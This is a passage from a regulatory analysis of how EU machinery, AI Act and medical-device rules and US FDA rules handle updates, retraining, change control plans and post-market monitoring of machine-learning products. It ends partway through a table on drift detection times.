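In the first case, a customer moves the robot from an ordinary warehouse to a cold store. The staff there wear hooded coats, and the detector, whose model is fixed, misses more of them. Nobody has modified the robot, so it isn't a new product under the Machinery Regulation. Similarly, under the device laws, a screening program doesn't become a new product when a clinic starts using it on older patients. The original approval stands, even though the miss rate may have risen more than it would after a typical update.

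The answer under the AI Act is less certain, because the Act defines intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use. In a similar case, which CERRE treats as unclear, a retailer uses a program to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then starts using it for all its vacancies without altering it.

A product's surroundings can also change when another product is updated. CERRE describes a hospital with AI systems from several vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor releases a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients, which changes the scores the alarm system receives. The alarms may become less reliable even though the alarm system itself hasn't changed and neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The Machinery Regulation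 partly addresses this problem by requiring the risk assessment to include interactions between machines that work together as a single unit.

### A retrained version that is worse for some people

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 people the robot meets use wheelchairs. The old detector misses nine people on foot and one wheelchair user. The manufacturer releases a retrained version that misses two people on foot and four wheelchair users. Total misses fall from ten to six, but the miss rate for wheelchair users rises from 1% to 4%.

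If the manufacturer foresaw the retraining, the update is not a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation. If the manufacturer did not foresee it, the classification depends on whether the update increases an existing risk. The update increases the risk for wheelchair users but not for people overall, and the definition doesn't specify which comparison to make.

Even if an authority looks at wheelchair users separately, whether the update is a substantial modification depends on the remedy. It is one if the manufacturer has to add a laser scanner and connect it to the safety controls, but not if reloading the old version or retraining the model again solves the problem, because the robot then needs no added guard. This condition makes sense for mechanical changes, where a serious new danger usually calls for new hardware. It fits learned components badly, because the obvious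 remedy when an update makes a model worse is often to replace the model.

If the robot has a type certificate, the manufacturer must report changes to the type, so a notified body might examine the new version before the manufacturer installs it in new robots. Robots already in use would receive the same update without an outside check.

Under the AI Act's test, the update would more probably count. CERRE gives retraining that alters accuracy across subgroups as an example of a change that may affect compliance. But it leaves open whether routine retraining on recent data of the same kind counts when results for different groups shift slightly. It recommends that the Commission's forthcoming guidelines include examples of changes that count and changes that don't, and performance thresholds where feasible. If the threshold were 2% for every group, the retrained detector would fail.

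A change that made a screening program find more disease overall but less in patients with cataracts would normally need a notified body's approval in the EU. In the US it would probably need a new 510(k), and the overall improvement alone might be enough to require one.

### A unit that learns from its operator

In the third case, an operator steers the robot past a packing table several times because the usual route is slow. The route planner learns the shortcut and starts using it on its own. If the manufacturer designed the planner to learn routes this way, it foresaw the change, which is therefore not a substantial modification. The same is true under the AI Act if the provider also documented and assessed this kind of learning beforehand.

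If the shortcut is dangerous, the robot probably exceeded the Machinery Regulation's limits on learned behaviour when it was sold, because it could already learn such a route. The original manufacturer is then responsible, which is sensible because the operator only drove the robot and may not have known that it was learning.

The device laws are stricter. Suppose staff at a clinic keep overriding the screening program when it rejects blurred photographs, and the program learns to accept blurrier ones. This saves time but could reduce sensitivity. EU device law has no general exemption like Article 43(4), and in the US the change could significantly affect effectiveness. Approving each change would take far longer than the program takes to make the next one, so the manufacturer would have to switch the learning off or get a plan for the changes authorised in advance.

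### A user who fine-tunes the system

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Suppose the warehouse owner fine-tunes the person detector on pictures from its own site, and the manufacturer did not plan for this.

Under Article 18 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine affected. An owner who substantially modified a robot, for example, would have to assess it, declare that it conforms and, for a learned safety function listed in Part A of Annex I, hire a notified body. Non-professional users who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

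But fine-tuning is a substantial modification only if it meets the condition about added protection. If fine-tuning makes the detector worse and the owner could fix it by restoring the old parameters, the owner does not become the manufacturer. The original manufacturer is responsible only for the robot as sold, so nobody has a manufacturer's duties for the changed detector. The owner still has duties as an employer under workplace safety law.

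The rule for importers and distributors is stricter. Under Article 17, they count as the manufacturer if they modify a product in a way that might affect compliance. A dealer who fine-tunes the detector before delivery could therefore take on duties that the customer would not have if they did the same work after delivery.

Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, replacing the original provider for that particular system. Since the 2026 amendments, the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Otherwise, a warehouse owner who modified a system would have to assess its network without knowing how the manufacturer had trained it.

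The AI Act has another rule for general-purpose models, such as large language models. *General-purpose AI models*, by the international law firm CMS, summarises Commission guidance from July 2025. A company that modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its duties then cover only the modification. But a company can become the provider of a high-risk *system* without changing the model. CERRE's example is a company that uses a general chatbot to build a tool for filtering job applicants.

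Under EU device law, a person who changes a device's intended purpose, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital may be able to use a separate exemption for devices it makes for its own patients. Under US rules, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use is a remanufacturer and has many of a manufacturer's duties.

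| Case | Machinery Regulation | AI Act's test | EU device law | US 510(k) rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model at a new site | Not a new product | Probably not | No approval needed | No new 510(k) |
| Retrained, worse for a subgroup | Substantial only if unplanned and new protection is needed | Probably substantial unless planned | Approval normally needed | New 510(k) probably needed |
| Learned from its operator | Not substantial if foreseen | Not substantial if determined in advance and documented | Approval needed if performance could change | New 510(k) needed if the effect could be significant |
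| Fine-tuned by the user | User becomes manufacturer only if the change is substantial | User becomes provider if the change is substantial | User takes on manufacturer's duties if compliance may be affected | User may become a remanufacturer |

### How much can a manufacturer foresee?

Both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act exempt changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and the manufacturer writes the description of those changes. A sentence such as "we will retrain the detector from time to time to improve its performance" could cover almost any later version. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, because its scope determines who will have to reassess the system later.

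The AI Act limits this choice more than the Machinery Regulation does. Under the Act, a provider must foresee the change in the conformity assessment itself and, for systems that keep learning, also describe it in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. The Machinery Regulation's definition requires only that the manufacturer foresaw or planned the change. It does not specify where the manufacturer must record this or in how much detail.

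However, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess a product's intended evolution, so a broad forecast adds to what they must assess. A manufacturer that claims to have foreseen every possible result of learning would have to assess the hazards of each one, which nobody could do convincingly for a person detector. The limits on learned behaviour also apply to learning that the manufacturer foresaw.

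These safeguards work fairly well for a robot that learns in use, but less well for updates. The rule against dangerous changes to settings covers changes made by the machine or its operators, so it does not clearly cover a new version from the manufacturer. The statement that the risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates is in the preamble, which helps courts interpret the Regulation but does not by itself create a duty. If the manufacturer certifies its own product, nobody outside the firm has to read the forecast of updates before the product is sold.

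The exemption would be easier to defend if authorities counted a change as foreseen only when the manufacturer had described it precisely enough for someone to assess its risks at the time. Unlike the vaguer sentence about retraining from time to time, this description would meet the standard: "We will retrain the same network on pictures from customers' sites, and release no version that misses more than 2% of any listed group."

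### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

The duty to assess intended evolution applies only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term that is not defined. The same term determines which learned safety functions always need assessment by a notified body. It could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or it could also cover models that were trained beforehand and then frozen, which are far more common.

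The practical difference between the two readings depends on whether the detector is sold separately or built into a machine. A frozen camera system sold separately as a protective device falls into Part B of Annex I even under the narrow reading, so it needs outside assessment until there are harmonised standards for learned detectors. A manufacturer that builds the same system into its warehouse robot could normally certify the robot without a notified body under the narrow reading, but would need one under the broad reading.

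The ordinary meaning of Annex I favours the narrow reading. It refers to "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" (quoted in Baker McKenzie, 2025), and a model with fixed parameters does not evolve by itself. If every trained model were self-evolving, the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add almost nothing. The drafting history also gives some support, because the Commission's proposal defined an "artificial intelligence system" by reference to the AI Act (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, 2021) and the final Regulation has no such definition. The legislators may have wanted to cover fewer systems, or to avoid relying on the AI Act while it was still under negotiation.

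Supporters of the broad reading can point to the preamble, where the European Union explains that these systems need outside assessment because of characteristics such as "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen network depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that keeps learning.

Both sides can use the next recital, which excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen model can no longer learn, which supports the narrow reading. But the exclusion also requires that the software be programmed only to execute certain functions, and nobody programmed the network's rule for recognising a person in a hooded coat, which supports the broader reading.

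There are also safety arguments on both sides. An outside assessor might notice gaps in a frozen model's training data that the manufacturer overlooked. But a test of a frozen model applies to every copy, while a test of a model that keeps learning may soon be out of date. Treating both alike would use up notified bodies' scarce time and give manufacturers one less reason to freeze a safety function.

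The testing and certification company Intertek supports the broad reading. It argues that the unpredictability regulators worry about comes from the training process, whether or not training continues after sale. Intertek summarises this position in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, and the full article is on the website of Cristal Standards (2025). The article suggests that many technologists would initially assume the narrow reading. Intertek has a commercial interest in the broad reading because it sells AI assurance services.

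The wording seems to favour the narrow reading slightly, while the legislators' stated reasons favour the broad one. A cautious manufacturer would probably have a notified body assess a frozen safety function, because if a court later rejected the narrow reading, a manufacturer that had relied on it would have put machines on sale without a compulsory assessment.

The Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation is meant to help, although it will not be legally binding. An editorial group of outside experts and national officials has been working on it since January 2025. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes "slow progress" on substantial modification after two meetings. The subgroup on AI safety functions had such a "wide variety of positions" that its leader wrote a base text for everyone to comment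 on. The report does not attribute the positions to individual members.

IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the Commission's machinery expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November. They cover protection against corruption of software and control systems, seating and restraints, vibration, and contact with overhead power lines. The first includes parts of the section on control systems, but not its limits on learned behaviour. In October the editorial group had not yet fully agreed on the draft on AI safety functions. The Commission aimed to publish the complete guide by the end of 2026, a few weeks before the Regulation starts to apply.

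## Approving future changes in advance

A regulator that approves a medical device built with machine learning must also decide how the manufacturer may change it afterwards. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) asks whether an approval should cover only the submitted version or also later versions that learn and adapt. Suppose a program that screens for eye disease finds 87% of cases in its trial. If the regulator approves only that version, the figure may fall to 80% when clinics buy new cameras, and a manufacturer that has a fix must wait for another approval before releasing it. If the program may change freely, the 87% figure will soon apply only to a version that clinics no longer use.

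FDA suggested a middle course in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. FDA can now approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The plan lists the changes that the manufacturer intends to make and the tests that each must pass. If a changed version passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without applying to FDA again.

### The statute

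The rule is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*§ 360e–4* in the U.S. Code). It applies to all devices, with or without AI. FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot sell a weak detector by promising that retraining will improve it later. A device cleared through the 510(k) procedure must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

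Read strictly, the safety condition would prevent FDA from approving plans for the devices that most need them, because a device that needs regular retraining to stay accurate despite drift is not safe without changes. FDA seems to read the condition less strictly. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) accepts changes meant to maintain safety as well as changes meant to improve it, and cites observed drift as one reason to retrain.

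The statute also requires a competitor that wants to use an updated device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version FDA cleared before any planned changes. Performance losses tolerated in one manufacturer's device therefore don't become another's starting point. But if the first manufacturer later gets a new 510(k) for the updated device, the updated version can serve as a predicate, and FDA does not intend to review again whether the changes made under the plan were adequate.

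Plans are optional, and adding one to a device already on sale requires a new submission. In FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), an industry participant welcomed the plans but asked why manufacturers could not establish one through a Special 510(k), a shorter procedure for changes to a manufacturer's own device. An FDA official replied that this might be difficult because of the amount of information FDA has to review. Manufacturers may be able to use the shorter procedure to amend a plan that FDA has already authorised.

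### What goes into a plan

FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 edition. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that, like the earlier edition, it includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios. Guidance does not bind manufacturers, but a manufacturer that departs from it has to persuade FDA that its approach meets the statute.

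In the *description of modifications*, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance it should produce. FDA recommends listing only a few specific, testable changes. For example, "we will retrain the same network on new scans to raise sensitivity from 87% to 90%" might be enough, but "we will improve the model" would not be.

The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It has four components:

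- Data management covers where new data will come from, how experts will establish the right answer for each case, and how the manufacturer will keep test data away from the people who train the model.
- Retraining covers which parts of the software may change and what prompts a new round, such as a certain quantity of new data.
- Performance evaluation covers the study design, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, all fixed in advance. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version.
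- Update procedures cover how the new version reaches users, what the manufacturer tells them, and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination with the others, because changes that are harmless separately may cause problems together. For example, a screening program might work well with a cheaper camera or after retraining for speed, but lose too much detail if both changes are made.

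FDA reviews the plan as part of the device. If the manufacturer cannot resolve FDA's objections to the plan, it can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised.

### Which changes fit

Three kinds of change are generally suitable for a plan: retraining the model on more data of the same type, accepting input from new equipment, and adapting the device to a particular group within the population it already serves. The changes must keep the device within its intended use and should normally also keep it within its indications for use, the more detailed statement of which patients and conditions it is for.

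The guidance illustrates the boundary with invented devices:

| Device | Change made under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung on the same X-rays |
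| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Imaging system sold with a drug | Faster detection with no unacceptable loss of accuracy | Use with a different dose of the drug |

The collapsed-lung example shows that good performance alone is not enough. The new function has the same sensitivity and specificity as the feeding-tube function, but FDA never agreed on how to test it or considered the consequences of a mistake. In the ventilator example, FDA had agreed to the change, but the manufacturer has to apply again because it could not follow the agreed method for establishing the right answers.

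### One update from test to release

Another of the guidance's examples is a program that monitors heart rhythm, blood pressure and other signals in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms. Its plan allows a retrained version if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's.

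The guidance uses letters for the figures, so suppose that the original program detects 900 of 1,000 recorded episodes of instability and gives 20 false alarms per 100 patient-days. The plan sets the margin at three percentage points. The manufacturer has to show, with a 95% confidence interval, that any loss of sensitivity is smaller than that. It runs two retrained versions on the same recordings:

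| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes missed that the original found | 25 | 50 |
| Episodes found that the original missed | 20 | 25 |
| Sensitivity | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| Largest loss compatible with the data | 1.8 points | 4.2 points |
| False alarms per 100 patient-days | 14 | 10 |
| Result | Release | Do not release |

Version A passes if the fall in false alarms is statistically significant. The manufacturer then records the results, updates the label, tells hospitals what has changed and releases the new version, which FDA does not have to approve.

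Version B's measured loss of sensitivity is 2.5 points, which is inside the margin, but the data cannot rule out a loss of more than three. The manufacturer must not release it under the plan, even though it halves the false alarms and some hospitals might prefer it. That preference does not change the decision, because the manufacturer and FDA agreed in advance how much sensitivity they would give up for fewer false alarms.

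The size of the test matters too. With only 100 episodes, a version that missed three episodes the original had found, but found two the original had missed, would show a loss of one point. The data would be compatible with a loss as large as 5.4 points, so this version would also fail.

The plan measures the margin from the original device, so later versions cannot each lose a further three points. This guards against bio-creep.

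In the guidance's second scenario for this device, the retrained program has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before but can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability but needs a new submission to do so, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

### When an update fails

The protocol should state that if a version fails its criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer will record the failure and not release the version. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file of recordings. This exception is reasonable but needs watching, because every repeat gives a bad version another chance to pass.

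A manufacturer that releases a version in breach of its plan is generally selling an illegal device. FDA can seize the device and ask a court to stop the sales.

An update may also pass its test and then do worse in hospitals. The guidance lists rollback, a return to an earlier version, among the questions a manufacturer should consider, but does not require it. A useful plan for the alarm program would specify what evidence triggers a rollback, who decides, and how long hospitals would wait for the old version. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have to work this out while patients were at risk.

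### Updates without a person in between

A plan must state whether a person reviews each update or the software installs it automatically. The guidance covers both approaches, including for models that learn continuously. It suggests that manufacturers set limits on what automatic updates may change.

Such limits work well when only one number can change. Suppose the screening program reports disease when its score exceeds a threshold, and each clinic's copy may move the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the threshold can only lower sensitivity and raise specificity, so the manufacturer needs to test just the two ends:

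| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 92% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 86% | 91% |

On those test patients, every setting in between has a sensitivity of at least 86% and a specificity of at least 84%. FDA could approve the whole range without knowing which setting each clinic's copy will use.

There is no comparable shortcut for a network that may change millions of parameters, because nobody knows which combination would be the worst. The software would have to test each new set of parameters before using it. If it did this every night on the same cases, it would gradually fit itself to those patients.

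Plans must also state whether every copy gets the same update. For local updates, the manufacturer should describe the conditions that justify differences between sites. In the ventilator example, only the hospitals concerned receive the retrained model. This may give their patients better treatment, but each local model needs its own test. If each test takes 363 patients with the disease, as in the earlier sample-size example, 100 hospitals with 100 different models would need about 36,300. Most hospitals could not supply 363 such patients, and pooling patients from all the hospitals would not show whether each model suits its own site.

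### Approving the test instead of the version

An ordinary performance-based requirement might read "the program must find at least 85% of cases". A change control plan instead sets a requirement for releasing each version of the program. The manufacturer may release a version only after a test with an agreed design has shown that it finds at least 85% of cases. FDA approves the first version and the test, but not the later versions, which don't exist yet at the time of approval.

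Unlike in a usual review, FDA must therefore judge whether the test would catch a bad version that nobody has built yet. An error in this judgment is more serious than an error about one version, because every later version goes through the same test. If the test set contains no patients with cataracts, for example, any update can work badly for those patients and still pass.

The manufacturer runs the test itself. Under the guidance, it must produce the information it would otherwise have sent to FDA and keep it in its own records. FDA may see those records at an inspection, perhaps long after the release. A plan is therefore partly a management-based requirement, and relies on the manufacturer to keep the test data separate and report failures honestly. For devices in the highest risk class, FDA must refuse a plan if the manufacturer's production does not meet the quality rules. This helps,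 but the PIP scandal showed that a firm with approved procedures can still hide a great deal.

*A decade of review in global regulation and research* describes an earlier FDA pilot programme, launched under a 2017 plan, that offered faster reviews to software developers who could demonstrate organisational excellence. The pilot went further than change control plans do because it relied mostly on trust in the firm. Under a change control plan, each version still has to meet a numerical threshold fixed in advance.

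### How manufacturers have used plans

There is little evidence on how plans are used. The usual counts of AI devices do not show how many have a plan or what changes the plans cover. FDA names the plan and its version number in the authorisation letter, so researchers could count plans by reading each letter. With more than 1,600 authorisations, that would be a lot of work, but language models might make it manageable. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* proposes using such models for this kind of research.

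One documented case is Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it through a De Novo request that included a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan. The new version had to reach the same sensitivity and specificity endpoints as the original device. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The manufacturer also had to show that, within a tolerance, the new version was no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

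The fixed endpoints prevent overall accuracy from falling below the original standard, no matter how many updates follow. But if the subgroup check compares each version only with the previous one, it could still allow bio-creep, in which small losses accumulate over successive updates.

Fibresolve is a frozen model that its manufacturer replaces, so it is not an example of an authorised device that keeps learning in use. When someone asked at the January 2025 webinar whether the guidance applies to such devices, FDA officials said that it does but named no authorised example. The devices in the guidance are all hypothetical. FDA is therefore clearly willing to consider devices that keep learning, but there is little evidence that it would authorise one.

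The public can see part of a plan. FDA recommends that the published summary list the planned changes, the test methods and the performance each version must reach, without disclosing trade secrets. The manufacturer should state on the label that the device has a plan and, after an update, summarise its current performance there. A hospital that reads both can compare the device's performance with what was required, but it will rarely have enough detail to check whether the test patients resembled its own.

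### Japan and the UK

Japan has had a similar scheme, known as IDATEN, since September 2020. A manufacturer asks the authorities to confirm its plan for post-approval changes. It can then make those changes by notifying the authorities, without applying for approval of each one. The US scheme normally requires only a record in the manufacturer's files. Notification gives the Japanese regulator a running list of changes, which would make it easier to connect a rise in complaints with a particular update.

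In 2022 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) included a project on AI devices that change over time in a reform programme. It named the project after the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same once every plank has been replaced. In 2023 the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada published joint principles for change control plans. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, these require planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable. The principles bring the three regulators' expectations closer together, but manufacturers must still meet each country's approval rules.

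### The EU reform

EU device law lacks the AI Act's exemption for planned changes, so a manufacturer could satisfy the AI Act and still need its notified body to approve a planned change. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* adds that the AI Act does not specify how precisely the provider must describe such changes.

The European Commission proposed a remedy on 16 December 2025 in COM(2025) 1023, its reform of the rules for medical devices and diagnostic tests. A manufacturer could agree a change control plan with its notified body and then make the listed changes without separate approval for each. This resembles the US scheme, except that many notified bodies would judge the plans instead of a single agency. Two bodies might approve different acceptance criteria for very similar programs, and manufacturers could choose which body to use.

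The proposal would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as the 2026 amendments did with machinery. Manufacturers would then have one set of rules on changes instead of two. But the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness would apply to devices only through device law, so patients' protection would depend on how fully the EU wrote them into that law.

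Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists other parts of the package, including the end of fixed five-year recertification. That change matters more for learned devices than for most others, because recertification gives the notified body an occasion to review all the updates together. If the EU drops it and also lets manufacturers update under a plan, that review will have to happen in the periodic audits.

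The proposal was not yet law on 6 December 2026. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament's health committee kept most of the Commission's text in its revisions, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In the Council, health ministers had not yet agreed on a position and were due to meet on 8 December. Parliament and the Council then have to agree on a common text.

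Industry has mostly been favourable. In *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026), the German pharmaceutical association Pharma Deutschland welcomed many improvements in the committee's draft report in July. Testing organisations are more worried. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband welcomes progress on the reform but warns that fewer independent checks could leave safety gaps. It represents Germany's technical inspection companies, some of which are notified bodies. These companies earn money from such checks, but that does not make the warning wrong. For patients, a plan can bring a better program sooner, but it removes an outside check on whether the program is better.

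### Where plans stop working

A plan covers only what the manufacturer foresaw. Suppose a new type of camera lens makes the skin-lesion program miss some melanomas, and the best remedy is to add a second kind of image. If the plan doesn't mention that kind of image, the manufacturer needs a new submission, however urgent the problem. A broader plan would allow more changes, but FDA could not judge the risks of vaguely described ones. Plans will probably help manufacturers most with routine retraining and new equipment, and least with unexpected problems.

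A plan also removes the need to file an application for each update it covers, but the manufacturer still has to run a study each time. A manufacturer that updated once a year might manage to enrol the 3,600 people in the earlier sample-size example. If it updated monthly and used new patients each time, it would need more than 43,000 a year.

The mix of patients in the test can decide the result. Suppose a program finds 98% of advanced cases and 80% of mild ones, and the plan requires a sensitivity of 85%. If 40% of the cases in the test set are advanced, sensitivity is

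0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 80% = 87.2%

and the program passes. If only 20% are advanced, the same program scores 83.6% and fails. A plan that fixes the threshold but not the mix therefore leaves the manufacturer a good deal of freedom. Fixing the mix for many years has its own cost, because a test set that matched patients in 2026 may not match those in 2032. FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they will supplement or replace older data, and this is probably one of the hardest parts of a plan to write well.

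Changes to general-purpose models are harder to approve in advance. FDA officials said at the webinar that the guidance covers generative AI but contains no specific recommendations for it. If a diabetes chatbot is built on another company's language model, every reply may change when that company replaces the model. A plan can list "switch to the supplier's next model" as a single change, but the chatbot's manufacturer cannot describe what the new model will do and may not learn what data the supplier used to train it. The manufacturer could still have a panel of doctors grade the new replies, but the plan would then depend almost entirely on that test, and users can send messages unlike any in it. A model that only sorts referral letters would be much easier to cover in such a plan.

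Finally, a plan permits updates but does not require them, and FDA does not treat it as a breach if a manufacturer never makes the planned changes. The eye-screening program could have a good plan for retraining on pictures from new cameras and still decline from 87% to 80% because the manufacturer had lost interest in the product or had not noticed the decline. Babic and colleagues argued in 2019 that regulators should concentrate more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for future changes. Monitoring and plans work best together, since a manufacturer needs evidence from actual use to know when to retrain.

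## Monitoring and enforcement after sale

A manufacturer can fix a decline in performance only if it notices the decline. With a learned component, the decline is often a change in a rate, such as more missed cases per hundred patients, which a single accident cannot reveal. Yet most enforcement after sale starts with an accident or a complaint.

### From first sign to sanction

Suppose an eye-screening program finds 90% of people with diabetic retinopathy. Clinics then buy a new camera, and the program finds only 85%.

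Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must have a monitoring plan for every device and write regular safety reports on all but the lowest-risk ones. It must also report trends, such as a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not serious on their own. Trend reporting suits drift better than most reporting rules do, but the manufacturer can count only incidents that somebody noticed.

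*Article 72* of the AI Act more directly requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. *Recital 155* describes this monitoring as key to handling the risks of systems that continue to learn after sale. Device manufacturers may include these elements in their existing monitoring plans.

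The Commission was originally supposed to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could tailor monitoring to their own organisation. Article 72 does not specify how large a decline in performance a plan must be able to detect. A plan that consisted only of "an annual review of performance" might therefore meet the wording, although an authority could object that it was not proportionate to the risk.

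Machinery manufacturers have weaker duties. Where the risk justifies it, they must test samples of machines on the market and investigate complaints. But they do not have to measure how many people a detector misses in use, at least until the Commission adds the AI Act's monitoring rules to the Machinery Regulation. US medical device manufacturers must keep and investigate complaints. FDA can order a study of certain devices or make one a condition of authorisation, but manufacturers have no general duty to measure accuracy after sale.

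Now suppose a patient loses sight after the program missed the disease. The manufacturer has to report the incident, and the time limits vary:

| | Report of a serious incident | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat | Set by member states |
| EU machinery | Immediately if a machine presents a risk; no fixed number of days | Set by member states |
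| AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for listed breaches; otherwise set by member states |
| US medical devices | 30 days; 5 working days in urgent cases | Civil penalties, seizure, court orders, prosecution |

The AI Act's reporting deadlines are in the European Commission's *Article 73*, which also gives the authority seven days to take appropriate measures after a report. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the Act covers harm a system causes indirectly, so a missed diagnosis can count. However, manufacturers of medical devices report under the AI Act only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which might include a program working much worse for one ethnic group. They would report a patient's loss of sight under device law alone.

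The manufacturer then investigates and proposes a correction. If the correction is not enough, EU authorities can restrict the product, order it withdrawn from sale, or order a recall, which also covers units customers already have. Most US recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can order one if a device would probably cause serious harm or death.

Failing to correct a non-compliant system carries the AI Act's €15 million fine, but the list of breaches subject to that fine does not include failing to monitor a system or report incidents. Member states set the penalties for those breaches, which could be much lower in some countries. The 2026 amendments give the Commission's AI Office stronger powers, including a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. But its exclusive powers do not extend to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, so national authorities will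 enforce the rules for devices and machinery.

Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act have formally applied since August 2026. The rules that define high-risk systems start later, so the two articles probably have little practical effect until then. The Commission published draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025), nearly two months after the Act's deadline for the final version.

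### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The quickest way to look for drift is to monitor the inputs. Software can record the brightness and sharpness of each photograph and compare this month's pictures with those from the trial. The comparison would detect a new camera within days, before anyone had confirmed a diagnosis, but it would not show whether accuracy had changed. The new camera might make every picture bluer without affecting the results, or lose enough contrast to hide small bleeds while the average brightness stays the same.

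The manufacturer can also monitor the program's outputs, such as the share of patients it flags. This works well for detecting large changes. Wong, Cao and colleagues reported in 2021 that the share of patients who triggered a widely used sepsis alert in 24 US hospitals rose from 9% to 21% early in the Covid pandemic.

Small declines are much harder to see this way. If 10% of patients have retinopathy and the program's specificity is 90%, it flags 18% of patients at 90% sensitivity and 17.5% at 85%. A fall in prevalence from 10% to 9.4% would have the same effect. In a week with 100 patients, chance alone typically moves the share flagged by about four percentage points.

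Measuring sensitivity requires comparing results with true outcomes, so someone has to find the missed cases. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, but most patients with a negative result go home. In this example, about one in 82 negative results is wrong, so specialists would have to examine an average of 82 patients with negative results to find each missed case. For other products, the true outcome becomes known late or never. A program that predicts five-year cancer risk needs five years of follow-up, and a robot that fails to detect someone who then steps aside may never receive a correction.

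### How long a small decline takes to detect

Suppose the manufacturer pays for specialists to examine 100 randomly chosen patients a week, regardless of what the program reported, and ten of them have the disease. If the program's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, the average number of cases it misses each week rises from 1 to 1.5. Weekly totals hardly help to detect this decline, because three or more misses occur in 7% of weeks before it and 18% of weeks after it.

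A *cumulative sum chart* adds up this weak evidence. The score starts at zero, rises by 7 points for each missed case and falls by 1 for each case found, but never goes below zero. The weights come from how well each result fits the lower sensitivity. A miss is 1.5 times as likely at 85% as at 90%, and a find is 0.944 times as likely:

ln(0.15/0.10) ≈ 0.405 and ln(0.85/0.90) ≈ −0.057

A missed case raises the score by about seven times as much as a detected case lowers it. If a miss adds 7 points and a detection subtracts 1, ten cases at 90% sensitivity change the score by an average of 7 − 9 = −2 points, so it keeps returning to zero. At 85% sensitivity, they change it by an average of 10.5 − 8.5 = 2 points, so it climbs until it reaches an alarm level.

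Treating the score as a random walk that starts at zero gives these averages:

| Alarm level | Time to detect a fall to 85% | Time between false alarms at 90% |
|---|---|---|
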